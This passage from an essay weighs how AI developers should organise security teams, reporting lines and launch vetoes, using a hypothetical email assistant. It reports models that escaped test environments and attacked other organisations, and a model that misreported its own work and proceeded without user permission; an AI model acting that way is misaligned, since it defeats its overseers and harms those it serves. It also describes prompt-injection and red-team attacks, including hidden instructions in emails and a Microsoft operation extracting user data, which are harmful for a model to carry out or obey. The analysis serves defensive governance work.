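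Microsoft's arrangement is also the best reason not to conclude much from that premise. A security team can find a flaw and insist that someone else fix it, without making the repair itself. Companies have long run software security this way, and staying outside the product team may make it easier to insist on repairs.

But someone still has to choose among the repairs, and some hurt customers more than others. If the security engineers tell the product team only to stop the assistant from forwarding private mail, the product team may remove the send function and lose half of what the product does. Or it may add a confirmation box that customers click without reading. The security engineers know which attacks each option leaves open, and the product engineers know how customers behave. The two teams therefore have a good reason to choose the repair together, but the choice might take only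 an afternoon, so it is a weak reason to merge them.

### Coming in late

The second premise is that companies bring in security staff late and that this is expensive. A survey covers something close to the first claim. ISACA, a professional association for people who work in information security, auditing and related fields, reports a 2024 survey of more than 1,800 cybersecurity professionals in *Nearly half of companies exclude cybersecurity teams when implementing AI solutions*. Of those surveyed, 45% had no part in developing, onboarding or implementing AI, and only 35% had a part in policy on its use.

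Security staff have become more involved in AI since then. In 2025, ISACA found that 40% had been involved in implementing AI, up from 29% the year before, and 47% had helped develop rules for governing it, up from 35%. ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* reports a sample of more than 3,800 professionals. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in 2026, 54% said they or their team had helped develop, onboard or implement AI. This looks like a European figure, because the article's comparison with the previous year matches ISACA's European results. Those results put involvement in 2025 at 46%, so the rise in 2026 was probably about eight points, not the fourteen that a comparison with the 40% figure would give.

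Like the IANS figures, these describe organisations in general rather than AI developers. The surveys also measure whether security staff took part, but not when, so someone who reviewed a finished chatbot the day before its launch could truthfully answer "involved". In 2024, 29% were involved and 45% were not, so the remaining 26% must have given some other answer. The 2025 figure therefore does not mean that 60% were left out.

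Neither ISACA nor Shi and colleagues measured how much time and work late repairs take, but the Gemini research illustrates why this varies so much. A weakness that can only be fixed through training has to wait for the next model or another round of training on the current one. Adding a warning to the prompt takes very little work, even after launch, and in the calendar test it stopped far more TAP attacks than the special training did. Finding a weakness late matters less when a repair like this is good enough.

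Joining the teams matters more when the flaw is in the design. Suppose the email firm's engineers build reading and sending as one function, and customers come to rely on an assistant that clears their inbox overnight. Separating the two then means rewriting the function and taking away something people pay for. If a security engineer had asked at the first planning meeting whether the assistant needs to send anything while it summarises, the team might have separated them with no extra work.

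A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the company could involve security earlier without merging its teams, by requiring a security engineer at the first design discussion. ISACA's figure for involvement rose by 11 points in a year, and the organisations behind that rise are unlikely to have all merged their teams.

But someone has to recognise which meetings concern security. Product engineers would probably invite a security engineer when they first let the assistant send email. They might not think to do so when they let it read attachments, even though attachments can contain hidden instructions. An embedded security engineer would hear about both changes. The second premise therefore gives some support to shared teams, mainly for products in which small changes can create serious vulnerabilities, but it doesn't support a shared chain of command.

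### What each side knows

Most of the research behind the third premise concerns people who build AI, and much of it is several years old. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites two earlier interview studies as background. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit how models learn or respond, and of defences against them. Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations and found that most machine learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine learning systems. Boenisch and colleagues interviewed 72 people and found little awareness of security and privacy threats, because practitioners put functionality ahead of security.

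Another older study, *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, found that practitioners often confused attacks on machine learning with unrelated threats. This confusion can mislead even a product team that is trying to be careful. For example, encrypting the customer's stored mail and requiring strong passwords are useful, but neither stops the assistant from following instructions in a stranger's email.

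Interviews by Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, pointed to three barriers that keep practitioners from deploying defences. Practitioners lacked educational resources and motivation from their institutions, they could not adequately assess their own risk, and their organisations' structures and goals discouraged defences in favour of other objectives.

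There is less evidence about what security staff do not know. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with people who monitor companies for attacks about how they might use language models in that work. The researchers introduced five risks specific to such models, including "model drift", in which a model's performance gets worse over time, because the participants were security experts but not necessarily machine learning experts. This was a precaution rather than a test of the participants' knowledge, and the study concerned AI for cyber defence. It makes a knowledge gap among security staff plausible but gives little indication of its size.

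The Gemini work has a better example of why a company needs both kinds of knowledge. Before running new attacks on Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues tested it with 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had developed against Gemini 2.0. The success rate dropped from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. A product team could easily have taken this as proof that the defence worked, but the researchers knew that a real attacker would adapt. They had their programs write new attacks, which succeeded much more often, as the table above shows. The two tests used different functions and data, so adaptation may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the researchers needed the habits of security work to doubt the 18% figure, and they could not have produced the training examples without knowing how models learn.

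If the problem is ignorance, though, a company could run a course on prompt injection for product engineers and one on model training for security engineers, and nobody would have to change teams. ISACA itself now offers a credential in AI security management. Such courses would address part of what Mink and colleagues found, and they are cheaper than a reorganisation.

Courses would do little about the third barrier, structure and goals. An engineer can learn exactly how hidden instructions work and still leave the send function open because her manager rewards new features and nobody asks about attacks. Some knowledge is also too local for a course, such as which functions the assistant has this month or which team added an exception to the mail filter. People learn that by working on the same product. The knowledge gap is therefore a reason for the teams to share tasks. The barrier of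 structure and goals is the only finding here that bears directly on whether the teams should share a manager, and it could support either answer. A shared manager could make security one of the product team's goals, or could put the launch date ahead of security for both teams.

### Testing at the speed of the product

Google DeepMind and Microsoft both found that people testing by hand could not keep up. At Google DeepMind, Shi and colleagues found their first successful attacks on Gemini manually, but soon found it impossible to expand this work, partly because a model can respond differently each time and partly because new versions came quickly. As the number of AI products and the range of risks grew at Microsoft, its red team built PyRIT, a tool that generates attacks and scores the results automatically.

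An old test result is also a poor guide to a new version. The Gemini researchers tested successive models from early 2024 onward and found that resistance to prompt injection did not improve in step with general ability. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. Some of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) felt that security was advancing more slowly than the technology. Another complaint was that ISO 27001, a widely used information security standard, does not suit AI because it assesses a system at a single point in time.

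None of this quite establishes the fourth premise. Neither company published how long its products waited for a security review, and the wait in any firm depends on how many changes arrive and how many people review them. In ISACA's 2025 survey, 55% of respondents said their cybersecurity teams were understaffed, and joining those teams with product development would not add reviewers.

The two companies describe automation, which a separate team can also use. Security engineers could run thousands of attacks overnight against every new version of the email assistant and send the product team a list of failures in the morning. There would be no queue, and nobody would need to move desks. For changes that resemble earlier ones, this seems better than joining the teams.

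Automated testing works for new features only if somebody has prepared the test. The Gemini programs needed a list of functions the model could call, realistic conversations containing private data, and a precise definition of a successful attack. When the email firm gives its assistant access to calendars, someone has to write all of that again, and the security team can do it in time only if it hears about the feature before customers do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* likewise leaves several tasks to people, including setting priorities and designing attacks that combine weaknesses in different parts of a system. In one operation, Microsoft's team carried out an attack that a test sending single prompts to the model would have missed. The team used prompts in a less common language to discover the names of internal functions, used a hidden instruction to generate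 a script that called those functions, and then ran the script to extract private user data.

Fast change is a reason not to make every small edit wait for review, but it is a much weaker reason to skip a final review before a major launch, when the company may want someone with no stake in the launch date to check the product before it ships.

### AI security as application security

An opposing view is that an AI assistant is an application like any other, so AI security is application security and the existing security team should own it. If this is correct, most of this discussion is unnecessary.

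A good deal of evidence supports this. Microsoft's red team examined a service that processed videos with generative AI and found that it ran an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video tool. An attacker could upload a specially made file and potentially reach internal resources. The service's engineers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, without retraining anything. The team also cites researchers who worked out the content of encrypted chatbot responses from the lengths of the pieces they were sent in. Only a more secure way of transmitting the responses could fix that. The 2026 attacks on OpenAI, Mistral and LiteLLM fit the same pattern, since they involved software packages and stolen or exposed credentials.

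Some practitioners already think along these lines. The practitioners in *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* saw security as a property of whole workflows with many components, while most academic research looked at individual models. Three of the 15 people interviewed for *Trust and Transparency in AI* said that existing security measures could work for at least part of their AI.

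Even for prompt injection, where the weakness is in the model, application security has a standard response, which is to limit what an untrusted component can do. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that organisations can manage the risk without making the model resistant. Microsoft's red team gives compatible advice in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which is to assume that a model that has read untrusted material may output anything, including any private information it was given. The team expects prompt injection to become manageable in the same way as the buffer overflow, a programming error that let attackers write into parts of memory they should not have reached. Engineers never eliminated buffer overflows, which were a serious problem in the early 2000s, but layers of defence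 and more careful design now largely contain them.

This view is persuasive about who should own the work. A second security team for AI would split the firm's knowledge of its own network and passwords, and the new team would have to relearn much of what the old one knows. However, the comparison with older flaws is inexact. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, so the database does not treat one as the other. A language model receives both as text, and Shi and colleagues do not expect training alone to solve the problem completely. The product therefore has to rely more on restrictions around the model, which quickly affect its purpose. For example, barring an assistant from sending anything after it reads a stranger's email makes it fairly safe but also prevents it from replying.

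The view also supports separate teams less than its holders might expect, because application security has itself moved from the final review into design. If AI security is the same kind of work, the security engineer should attend the email assistant's planning meetings for the same reasons as any other product's. The existing team would mainly need to add a way to get its attack examples into the model's training. Ordinary application security has no equivalent step, and in the email firm the research team would have to agree to it.

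## Setting reporting lines and the power to stop a launch

If the email firm's research team refuses to use the security engineers' attack examples in training, someone above both teams has to settle the dispute, and the reporting lines determine who. They also determine whose view prevails when the head of product wants to launch on Monday and a security engineer wants another three weeks. Sharing tasks or teams does not remove the need to choose who decides, because people who work together every day can still disagree about whether a product is ready.

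### The case for a separate chain of command

Suppose the email assistant is due to launch on 1 June. In the last week of May, a security engineer finds that it follows instructions hidden in an email about once in twenty attempts, and that a proper repair will take three weeks. The head of product can easily see the drawbacks of a delay, because she has announced the date, a rival may launch first, and her bonus depends on shipping. The harm from launching on time is much harder to see. Perhaps no attacker will notice the flaw, and if one does, customers will bear most of the loss, possibly months later. She can decide in good faith that one in twenty is acceptable and still give the finding too little weight because she wants to launch.

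If she also sets the engineer's pay, he soon learns which findings she welcomes. Next time, without being told to, he may rate a flaw "medium" that he would once have rated "high", or spend less time testing the part he suspects. The chief executive, who might have accepted a delay, then reads a report that lists no serious problems and approves the launch. Preventing this loss of information is the main reason to give reviewers a different boss.

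Changing reporting lines helps less when top executives hear a warning and go ahead anyway. Most of what journalists reported about OpenAI's security in 2026 fits this pattern. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI's models later escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

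*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites five people familiar with the matter. They said that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and had taken them to top leaders and the board. Some staff concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

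These accounts come from a small number of mostly unnamed people, and employees who felt ignored are the most likely to talk to a reporter. If the accounts are accurate, they count against a simple argument for separation. The warnings reached executives without a manager softening them, but those executives were under the same pressure to ship as a head of product. A CISO reporting to them could have given an honest report and still failed to persuade them.

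The evidence that reviewers learn to keep quiet is thinner, and it concerns safety staff. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious interest in seeing it that way. But even a justified dismissal can frighten the remaining staff if they cannot tell what the grounds were.

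### Whether outsiders know enough

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, has argued the opposite for safety teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo in which he told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. On this view, reviewers from another department get involved only at the end, work from a checklist, and hear only what the product's builders have to tell them.

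The objection is right about reviewers' knowledge, since someone outside the product team can easily miss a small but risky change. Good security can make this problem worse. Reuters' sources complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code repositories with strict access controls. Those controls make theft harder, but they also keep out reviewers from other departments unless the rules make an exception for them.

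However, most of this knowledge comes from working alongside the product team, so an embedded security engineer can have it while the CISO still sets her pay. Colleagues may be more guarded around her because she answers to someone else. A standing right to read designs, code and test results partly makes up for this, but no rule can make colleagues mention a vague worry in casual conversation.

Outside reviewers have the hardest time getting access. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to honour chief executive Sam Altman's public commitment, made on 12 September 2026, to give independent evaluators continuing access like an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that it has not abandoned its safety commitment. Such access would largely answer the objection about knowledge, but it depends on the goodwill of the company under review.

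Separation also creates a bias. A CISO takes the blame for a break-in but rarely for a feature that came out a month late, so he may object too often. Product engineers then look for ways around him, such as calling a launch a "limited test". A company with independent reviewers therefore has to limit their grounds for stopping a launch and the time they can take.

### Four powers inside one reporting line

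People speak of a reporting line as one thing, but it usually bundles several powers that a company can hand to different people.

| Power | What can go wrong if the head of product holds it |
|---|---|
| Setting pay, promotion and dismissal | The reviewer softens findings that would delay a launch |
| Setting priorities | The reviewer spends the week on harmless features |
| Blocking a launch | The reviewer's objection is only advice |
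| Going to the board | The directors hear only the head of product's account |

Priorities are the easiest of these to share. Because the product team knows what it will build next month, it can set most of an embedded engineer's tasks. The CISO can reserve one day a week for the engineer to work on whatever she thinks is most dangerous, so that nobody can steer her away from it entirely.

Giving a safety reviewer a different boss does not change the incentives she has from owning equity. When OpenAI advertised for a safety executive in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus equity, as Fortune (2025) reported. A reviewer who owns shares gains when a successful launch raises the company's value and loses if a disaster lowers it, so equity gives her a reason for caution as well as a reason to approve launches.

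The power to block a launch is of little use unless the person who uses it has some protection. A security engineer who gets a poor appraisal after stopping one launch may hesitate to stop another. Access to the board does not solve this by itself. Korbak and colleagues say that Balesni had discussed his work on industry-wide commitments with board members and senior executives before OpenAI dismissed him. OpenAI disputes their account of why he lost his job, but on either account he lost it despite having spoken to directors. A board that wants candid reports from the CISO should have a say in whether the chief executive can remove the CISO.

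### Five possible bosses for the security team

The email firm could place its CISO under any of three executives, under the chief executive, or under a committee of the board.

| The CISO reports to | What the firm gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product | Early news of features, and a boss who can move engineers onto repairs | One person weighs each repair against the launch date |
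| Head of research | Access to training, so that attack examples get into the next model | Distance from apps, laptops and customer data, and a boss whose own staff need watching |
| Technology chief | Authority over servers, tools and the release pipeline | The boss built many of the systems under review |
| Chief executive | Equal rank with the head of product, and nobody in between to soften bad news | A busy boss who also wants the launch |
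| Board committee | Protection from every executive | Part-time supervisors who cannot assign engineers |

Security teams guard against insiders as well as outsiders, and the people with the best access to a model's weights mostly work in research. A head of research who managed the security team would set the pay of the people checking on the research department.

Microsoft's arrangement resembles the first and third rows of the table. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, Microsoft states that its CISO reports to the executive vice president of Cloud + AI, whose group builds the Azure cloud service. Revenue from Azure and other cloud services grew 41% that year, so the head of security works for an executive with a fast-growing product to sell. But Microsoft gives some of the powers to other groups. A council of deputy CISOs approves the company's security risk assessment and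 determines how much risk is appropriate. The full board plans to review cybersecurity at least quarterly. The CISO and his boss are both among those who present to it, which may make it awkward for the CISO to disagree with his boss in the meeting.

According to the annual report for 2025 from Alphabet, Google's parent company, a Vice President of Privacy, Safety, and Security leads the company's security teams. The report doesn't name the vice president's boss. Senior management regularly discusses cybersecurity with the board's Risk and Compliance Committee. Alphabet's Internal Audit department has its own cybersecurity team, which independently tests the company's controls. This second team is useful whoever the vice president reports to, because people who build and run a control are poor judges of whether it works.

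OpenAI's reporting line for security is known only secondhand. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a web article that relies on reporting by The Information, puts security under Greg Brockman, the company's president. His work clearly extends to the commercial side, since he called the chief revenue officer in August to tell her that her time at the company was ending, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity*.

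Reuters reported a second change at OpenAI that is closer to joining security with product work. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, recently took charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. One source said that in August he moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure. This is the best argument for the top row of the table, because a CISO who asked a rival executive for that many engineers would probably have had to wait a long time for an answer. But the same authority would let a product executive call those engineers back when a launch fell behind.

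A board committee is better at holding the power to stop a launch than at managing a team. When OpenAI (2024) set up its Safety and Security Committee in May of that year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, so he sat on the body that would judge his own decisions. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, reported that he left the committee that September. OpenAI said at the time that the committee would oversee launches with the full board and could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with. It also promised the committee regular contact with the safety and security teams. Without that contact, the directors would learn of a problem only if an executive chose to mention it.

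At a company as small as the email firm, the chief executive is probably the best boss for the CISO. The firm has few managers, the CISO needs to argue with the head of product as an equal, and four security engineers can easily stay close to the product without reporting to it. A large developer has a better case for having the CISO report to the technology chief, who controls more of the systems that need repair, provided that directors have a say over the CISO's pay and dismissal. This judgement is based on incentives, not on a count of break-ins under different bosses.

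### What happened to safety teams in 2026

OpenAI and Google both moved safety teams in 2026. These moves are evidence about AI security teams only by analogy, because safety and security teams do different work and need different things from researchers.

In July, OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese and gave her the new title of Vice President of Research and Safety, according to The Next Web, citing Wired. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Critics argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If Intelligibberish is right that safety already reported to Chen earlier in the year, the main effect of the July change was to add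 a manager between him and the head of safety.

Chen's memo also gave a reason for the change that both sides could cite. He wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and that "release cycles have come down greatly in turn". Shorter cycles leave less time for a check at the end, which favours involving safety staff early. They also increase the pressure on an executive who is responsible for both the research schedule and safety.

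The critics' prediction was soon tested when, in late September, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports Jain's account that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without the user's permission. So a safety team inside a research organisation can help stop a major launch.

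It is one case, though, and it came after a summer of reports about AI systems out of control, when another bad release would have been very damaging to OpenAI. A research executive also has his own reasons to dislike such faults, since a model that misreports its work is a worse product. A weakness in the access controls around the weights does not affect the model's answers, so a security team under the same executive could expect less support from him.

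In August, a dispute arose over OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and split its work among existing teams. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for particular subjects, but they disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team.

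The name matters less than two practical points. Someone has to be able to put the separate findings together, and by OpenAI's account Jain can. Someone also has to be able to stop a launch because of them, and the dispute does not settle who. ("Cybersecurity" here probably means the risk that a model helps hackers, which is AI safety. It does not mean that Jain protects OpenAI's own systems.)

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people away from the researchers at DeepMind and into the organisation that handles lobbying and public policy. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and become less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. If they are right, the move took the team further from the models without making it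 more independent. The policy organisation has no launch deadlines to meet, but it does have an interest in how risky the company's products appear. A security team that moved to the legal or communications department could have the same problem.

### Second lines, vetoes and double approvals

A company can divide authority over the CISO by adding a second reporting line, which managers often call a "dotted line". The CISO takes everyday direction from one executive but also answers to someone else, who meets the CISO privately and has a say in the CISO's appointment, pay and dismissal.

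Internal auditors have long worked this way. Under its charter, Alphabet's *Audit Committee* reviews the appointment of the executive in charge of internal audit and oversees the audit department's independence and annual plan. The committee's chair also meets that executive separately at least once a quarter. The regular schedule is useful because the auditor can raise a problem without having to request a private conversation, which would alert everyone that something was wrong. The email firm could copy this by asking one director who does not work for the company to meet the CISO every three months.

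An employee with a second reporting line can get conflicting instructions from two bosses. Second lines also work too slowly to stop an imminent launch, although a quarterly meeting can reveal a pattern of ignored warnings.

A veto with appeal can. It might work like this at the email firm:

1. The CISO may stop a launch on any of a few grounds agreed in advance, such as a working attack that sends private mail to a stranger.
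2. The head of product may appeal to the chief executive within two working days, and the launch waits in the meantime.
3. Each of them writes one page. The chief executive decides, signs the decision and gives a reason.
4. The board receives all three documents at its next meeting.

The chief executive makes the final decision with or without a veto, but the veto changes who has to persuade her. Normally a worried engineer must convince a busy executive to stop something already under way. With a veto, the launch stops unless the head of product can convince the chief executive to restart it, and she has to accept the risk in her own name. The arrangement fails if she grants every appeal, although the board would at least see that she had.

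Some companies may prefer to require approval from both the head of product and the CISO before a launch. Each then has a veto, so someone else must be able to break a deadlock. The benefit of the second approval depends on how independently the two review the product. Suppose each would miss a serious flaw one time in five. If they examine the product separately, both will miss it about one time in twenty-five. But if they rely on the same test report, they will tend to miss the same flaws, and both will miss it close to one time in five. Adding a second approver also leads to more mistaken objections. If each wrongly objects to one sound launch in ten, and they do so independently, 19% of sound launches will meet an objection.

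Two signatures therefore make sense for rare decisions with large consequences, such as letting an assistant send email or releasing a new model. Requiring them for minor changes, such as a button's colour, would only teach people to sign without reading.

### NASA's technical authority

People who want AI companies to separate these functions often look to older industries. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left and argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. NASA is a closer precedent for reporting lines.

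The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam insulation had struck its left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam. The shuttle programme was responsible for schedule, cost and safety, and its safety staff depended largely on the programme for their funding. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had gradually begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

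The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would follow hazards throughout the shuttle's life, as well as verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Of the four powers, the board wanted to take the money and the power to block away from the programme's managers.

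The 2006 launch of the shuttle Discovery shows how such a separation works under pressure. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because they were still worried about foam. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The two objectors did not appeal further, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely, though that does not prove Griffin was right. Everyone knew who had objected, why, and who had accepted the risk.

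The NASA precedent applies best to AI security decisions that resemble a waiver. When the email firm launches with a known weakness, someone is granting an exception to the firm's own security rules, and that person should not also be responsible for meeting the launch date. The precedent applies less well to everyday work. NASA flew a few shuttle missions a year to detailed written requirements, while an AI company may change its product several times a day and has no settled standard for how often a prompt injection may succeed. An independent authority needs requirements to enforce, so the firm would have to write some first. AI security teams also face attackers who study the product for weaknesses and change tactics after each fix, which NASA's engineers did not.

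### Legal duties in the EU and California

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security that covers "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. Companies that sign the code commit to defining who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation and to giving those people adequate resources.

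The code separates four kinds of responsibility and describes an arrangement that it presumes to be sufficient:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the code's model arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the activity that creates it, such as the head of research or product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not also run such an activity |
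| Assurance that the controls work | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The row on support and monitoring comes close to putting separation into European rules, while the row above it keeps the head of product responsible for the risks she creates. The code also asks signatories to give staff who assess these risks enough independence, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. Under this model, a single executive in charge of both research and safety could not fill the monitoring role. OpenAI's July reorganisation did not necessarily break the code, because the company may have given that role to somebody else, and signatories can show in other ways that they have assigned responsibility properly.

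The code is voluntary, and a company that does not sign has to show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. It also leaves out much of AI security. It covers the theft of a powerful model's weights, but the email firm could let strangers read its customers' mail without creating a systemic risk. Other European laws, including those on data protection, would apply to that.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prescribes much less. It requires developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights and what internal governance ensures that staff follow the framework. The law does not assign responsibility to a particular officer or set that officer's reporting line. A company whose CISO reports to the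 head of product can comply, as long as it describes its governance truthfully and does what it has described.

The California law gives more support to the power to go to the board. It forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a serious danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Thefts of weights can count as critical safety incidents if they lead to death or injury, so security staff who guard the weights would probably qualify. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for such reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses at least quarterly with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. An engineer at such a company can therefore reach the directors without going through her manager, but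 only about catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act. To report an ordinary flaw in an email assistant, she has only the routes her company chooses to provide.

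## Choosing a team structure

Reporting lines determine who settles disputes about security, but most security questions never become disputes. When a product engineer asks whether her design is safe, how soon she gets a good answer depends on where the security engineers work and how the company divides their time.

Most companies use one of five structures or a mixture of them. A company can keep its security specialists in a central team that answers product teams' questions, embed them in product teams, or rely on security champions among the product engineers. Some large companies keep a central team and add a deputy CISO for each product division. In a full merger, the company dissolves the security team, and its members join product teams and report to product managers.

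### How a request travels

Suppose the email firm wants its assistant to pay invoices. A product engineer has built a version that reads an invoice in the customer's inbox, copies the bank details and sends the payment. She worries that a stranger could email a fake invoice and wants help.

If the firm has a central security team, a product engineer who wants its help fills in a form and waits. A few days later, a security engineer picks up her request. He may never have worked on her product, so he spends a day reading the design before he can suggest anything, and her next request may go to somebody else. This structure suits a firm that has few launches or whose products all raise similar security questions. The specialists see every product, so they notice when three teams have made the same mistake, and there are enough of them to cover nights and holidays. The main drawback is the wait.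 As the queue grows, product engineers ask later or stop asking, and the security team then sees only the launches that someone chooses to report.

An embedded security engineer would have heard about the invoices at the first planning meeting. She might have suggested then that the assistant pay only suppliers the customer has paid before, so there would have been no request to send. Embedding suits products where a small change can do a lot of damage, such as an assistant that spends money. It is expensive because each team needs a specialist even in months when it builds nothing risky. The team may also leave all security to her, or it may fall behind schedule and gradually turn her into one more product engineer. She sees less of other specialists, so she may not hear that another team has already solved her problem.

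If the team has a security champion, the engineer asks this colleague, who spends about a day a week on security. The champion knows the code and has had enough training to recognise a false invoice as a possible prompt injection. He can handle simpler requests himself, but would probably pass a question about payments to the central team, with a description that saves the reviewer a day of reading. Champions suit firms with many teams that ship many small changes. The product teams lose engineering time, which doesn't appear in the security budget. When a deadline approaches, the champion's manager may reassign that day to product work without anyone noticing until a weak design reaches customers. A keen champion may also approve something he doesn't understand.

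A deputy CISO is too senior to read the code. The engineer's request goes to the deputy's staff, if he has any, while the deputy decides whether the division should accept the risk of automatic payments at all. He attends the division head's meetings, where he can ask for the engineers needed for a repair, and he tells the CISO what the division has decided. Deputies suit companies whose divisions differ so much that one person cannot judge them all. They add senior salaries and another layer of meetings. A deputy without staff helps the engineer little, because the request still goes to the central queue.

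After a full merger, the invoice problem goes on the product team's task list, and the team's manager decides who works on it and when. This is sensible at a start-up with one product and ten engineers, where a security team would be one person. In a larger firm, some security work, such as watching the network at night or guarding the model's weights, belongs to no product, and product managers have little reason to assign people to it. The security specialists also lose the separate chain of command that would protect them if they objected to a launch.

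### Counting the days

Whether a structure works also depends on how much time the security staff have. Suppose the email firm has grown to 300 product engineers in 15 teams, with 12 security staff who each work 20 days a month, or 240 days in total. Operations (alerts, incidents, access requests and urgent updates) take 60% of that time, or 144 days, which leaves 96 days a month for reviews.

The product teams make 40 launches a month, and each review takes three days, so the firm needs 120 days of reviewing a month. The security staff have 96 days, enough to review 32 launches, so the other eight go out unreviewed.

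| Structure | Days available for reviews (120 needed) | Days available for operations (144 needed) | Result each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central team of 12 | 96 | 144 | 8 launches go unreviewed |
| Central team and a champion in each team | 156 | 144 | Every launch gets a review, with 36 days to spare |
| 6 embedded engineers and 6 central staff | 120 | 120 | Operations fall 24 days short |
| 3 of the 12 become deputies and spend half their time on planning and reporting | 66 | 144 | 18 launches go unreviewed |
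| Full merger | 240 days for both, as product managers decide | Shared with reviews | The firm is 24 days short, and at least 3 teams have no specialist |

In the second row, each of the 15 teams contributes four days of its champions' time a month. The total of 60 days is enough to review the 20 lowest-risk launches. The central team then needs only 60 of its 96 days for the other 20 launches, and can use the remaining 36 to train champions and check some of their reviews. The champions' work takes the equivalent of three full-time product engineers, or 1% of the product engineers' time.

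Champions will probably be slower than specialists, but the plan works even if they are much slower. If a champion needs six days for each review, the 60 days cover ten launches, and the central team can still review the other 30 in 90 days. The queue returns only if champions take more than seven and a half days per review. Sorting launches incorrectly is a bigger danger. If one launch in twenty is wrongly labeled low-risk, about one risky launch a month gets only a champion's review.

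Embedding would fix the shortage of reviews but leave too few people to answer alarms, which is arguably worse. The six embedded engineers would supply the 120 days that reviews need, but the six people left in the centre would have only 120 days for operations that take 144. The 24-day shortfall equals the time needed to review the eight launches that previously went unreviewed.

Six people are also too few to embed in 15 teams. If each joins one team, nine teams have nobody, and those nine make 24 launches a month if launches are spread evenly across teams. If the six divide all 15 teams among themselves, each covers two or three and spends all 20 days on reviews. That leaves no time for the early planning meetings that were the main reason to embed them.

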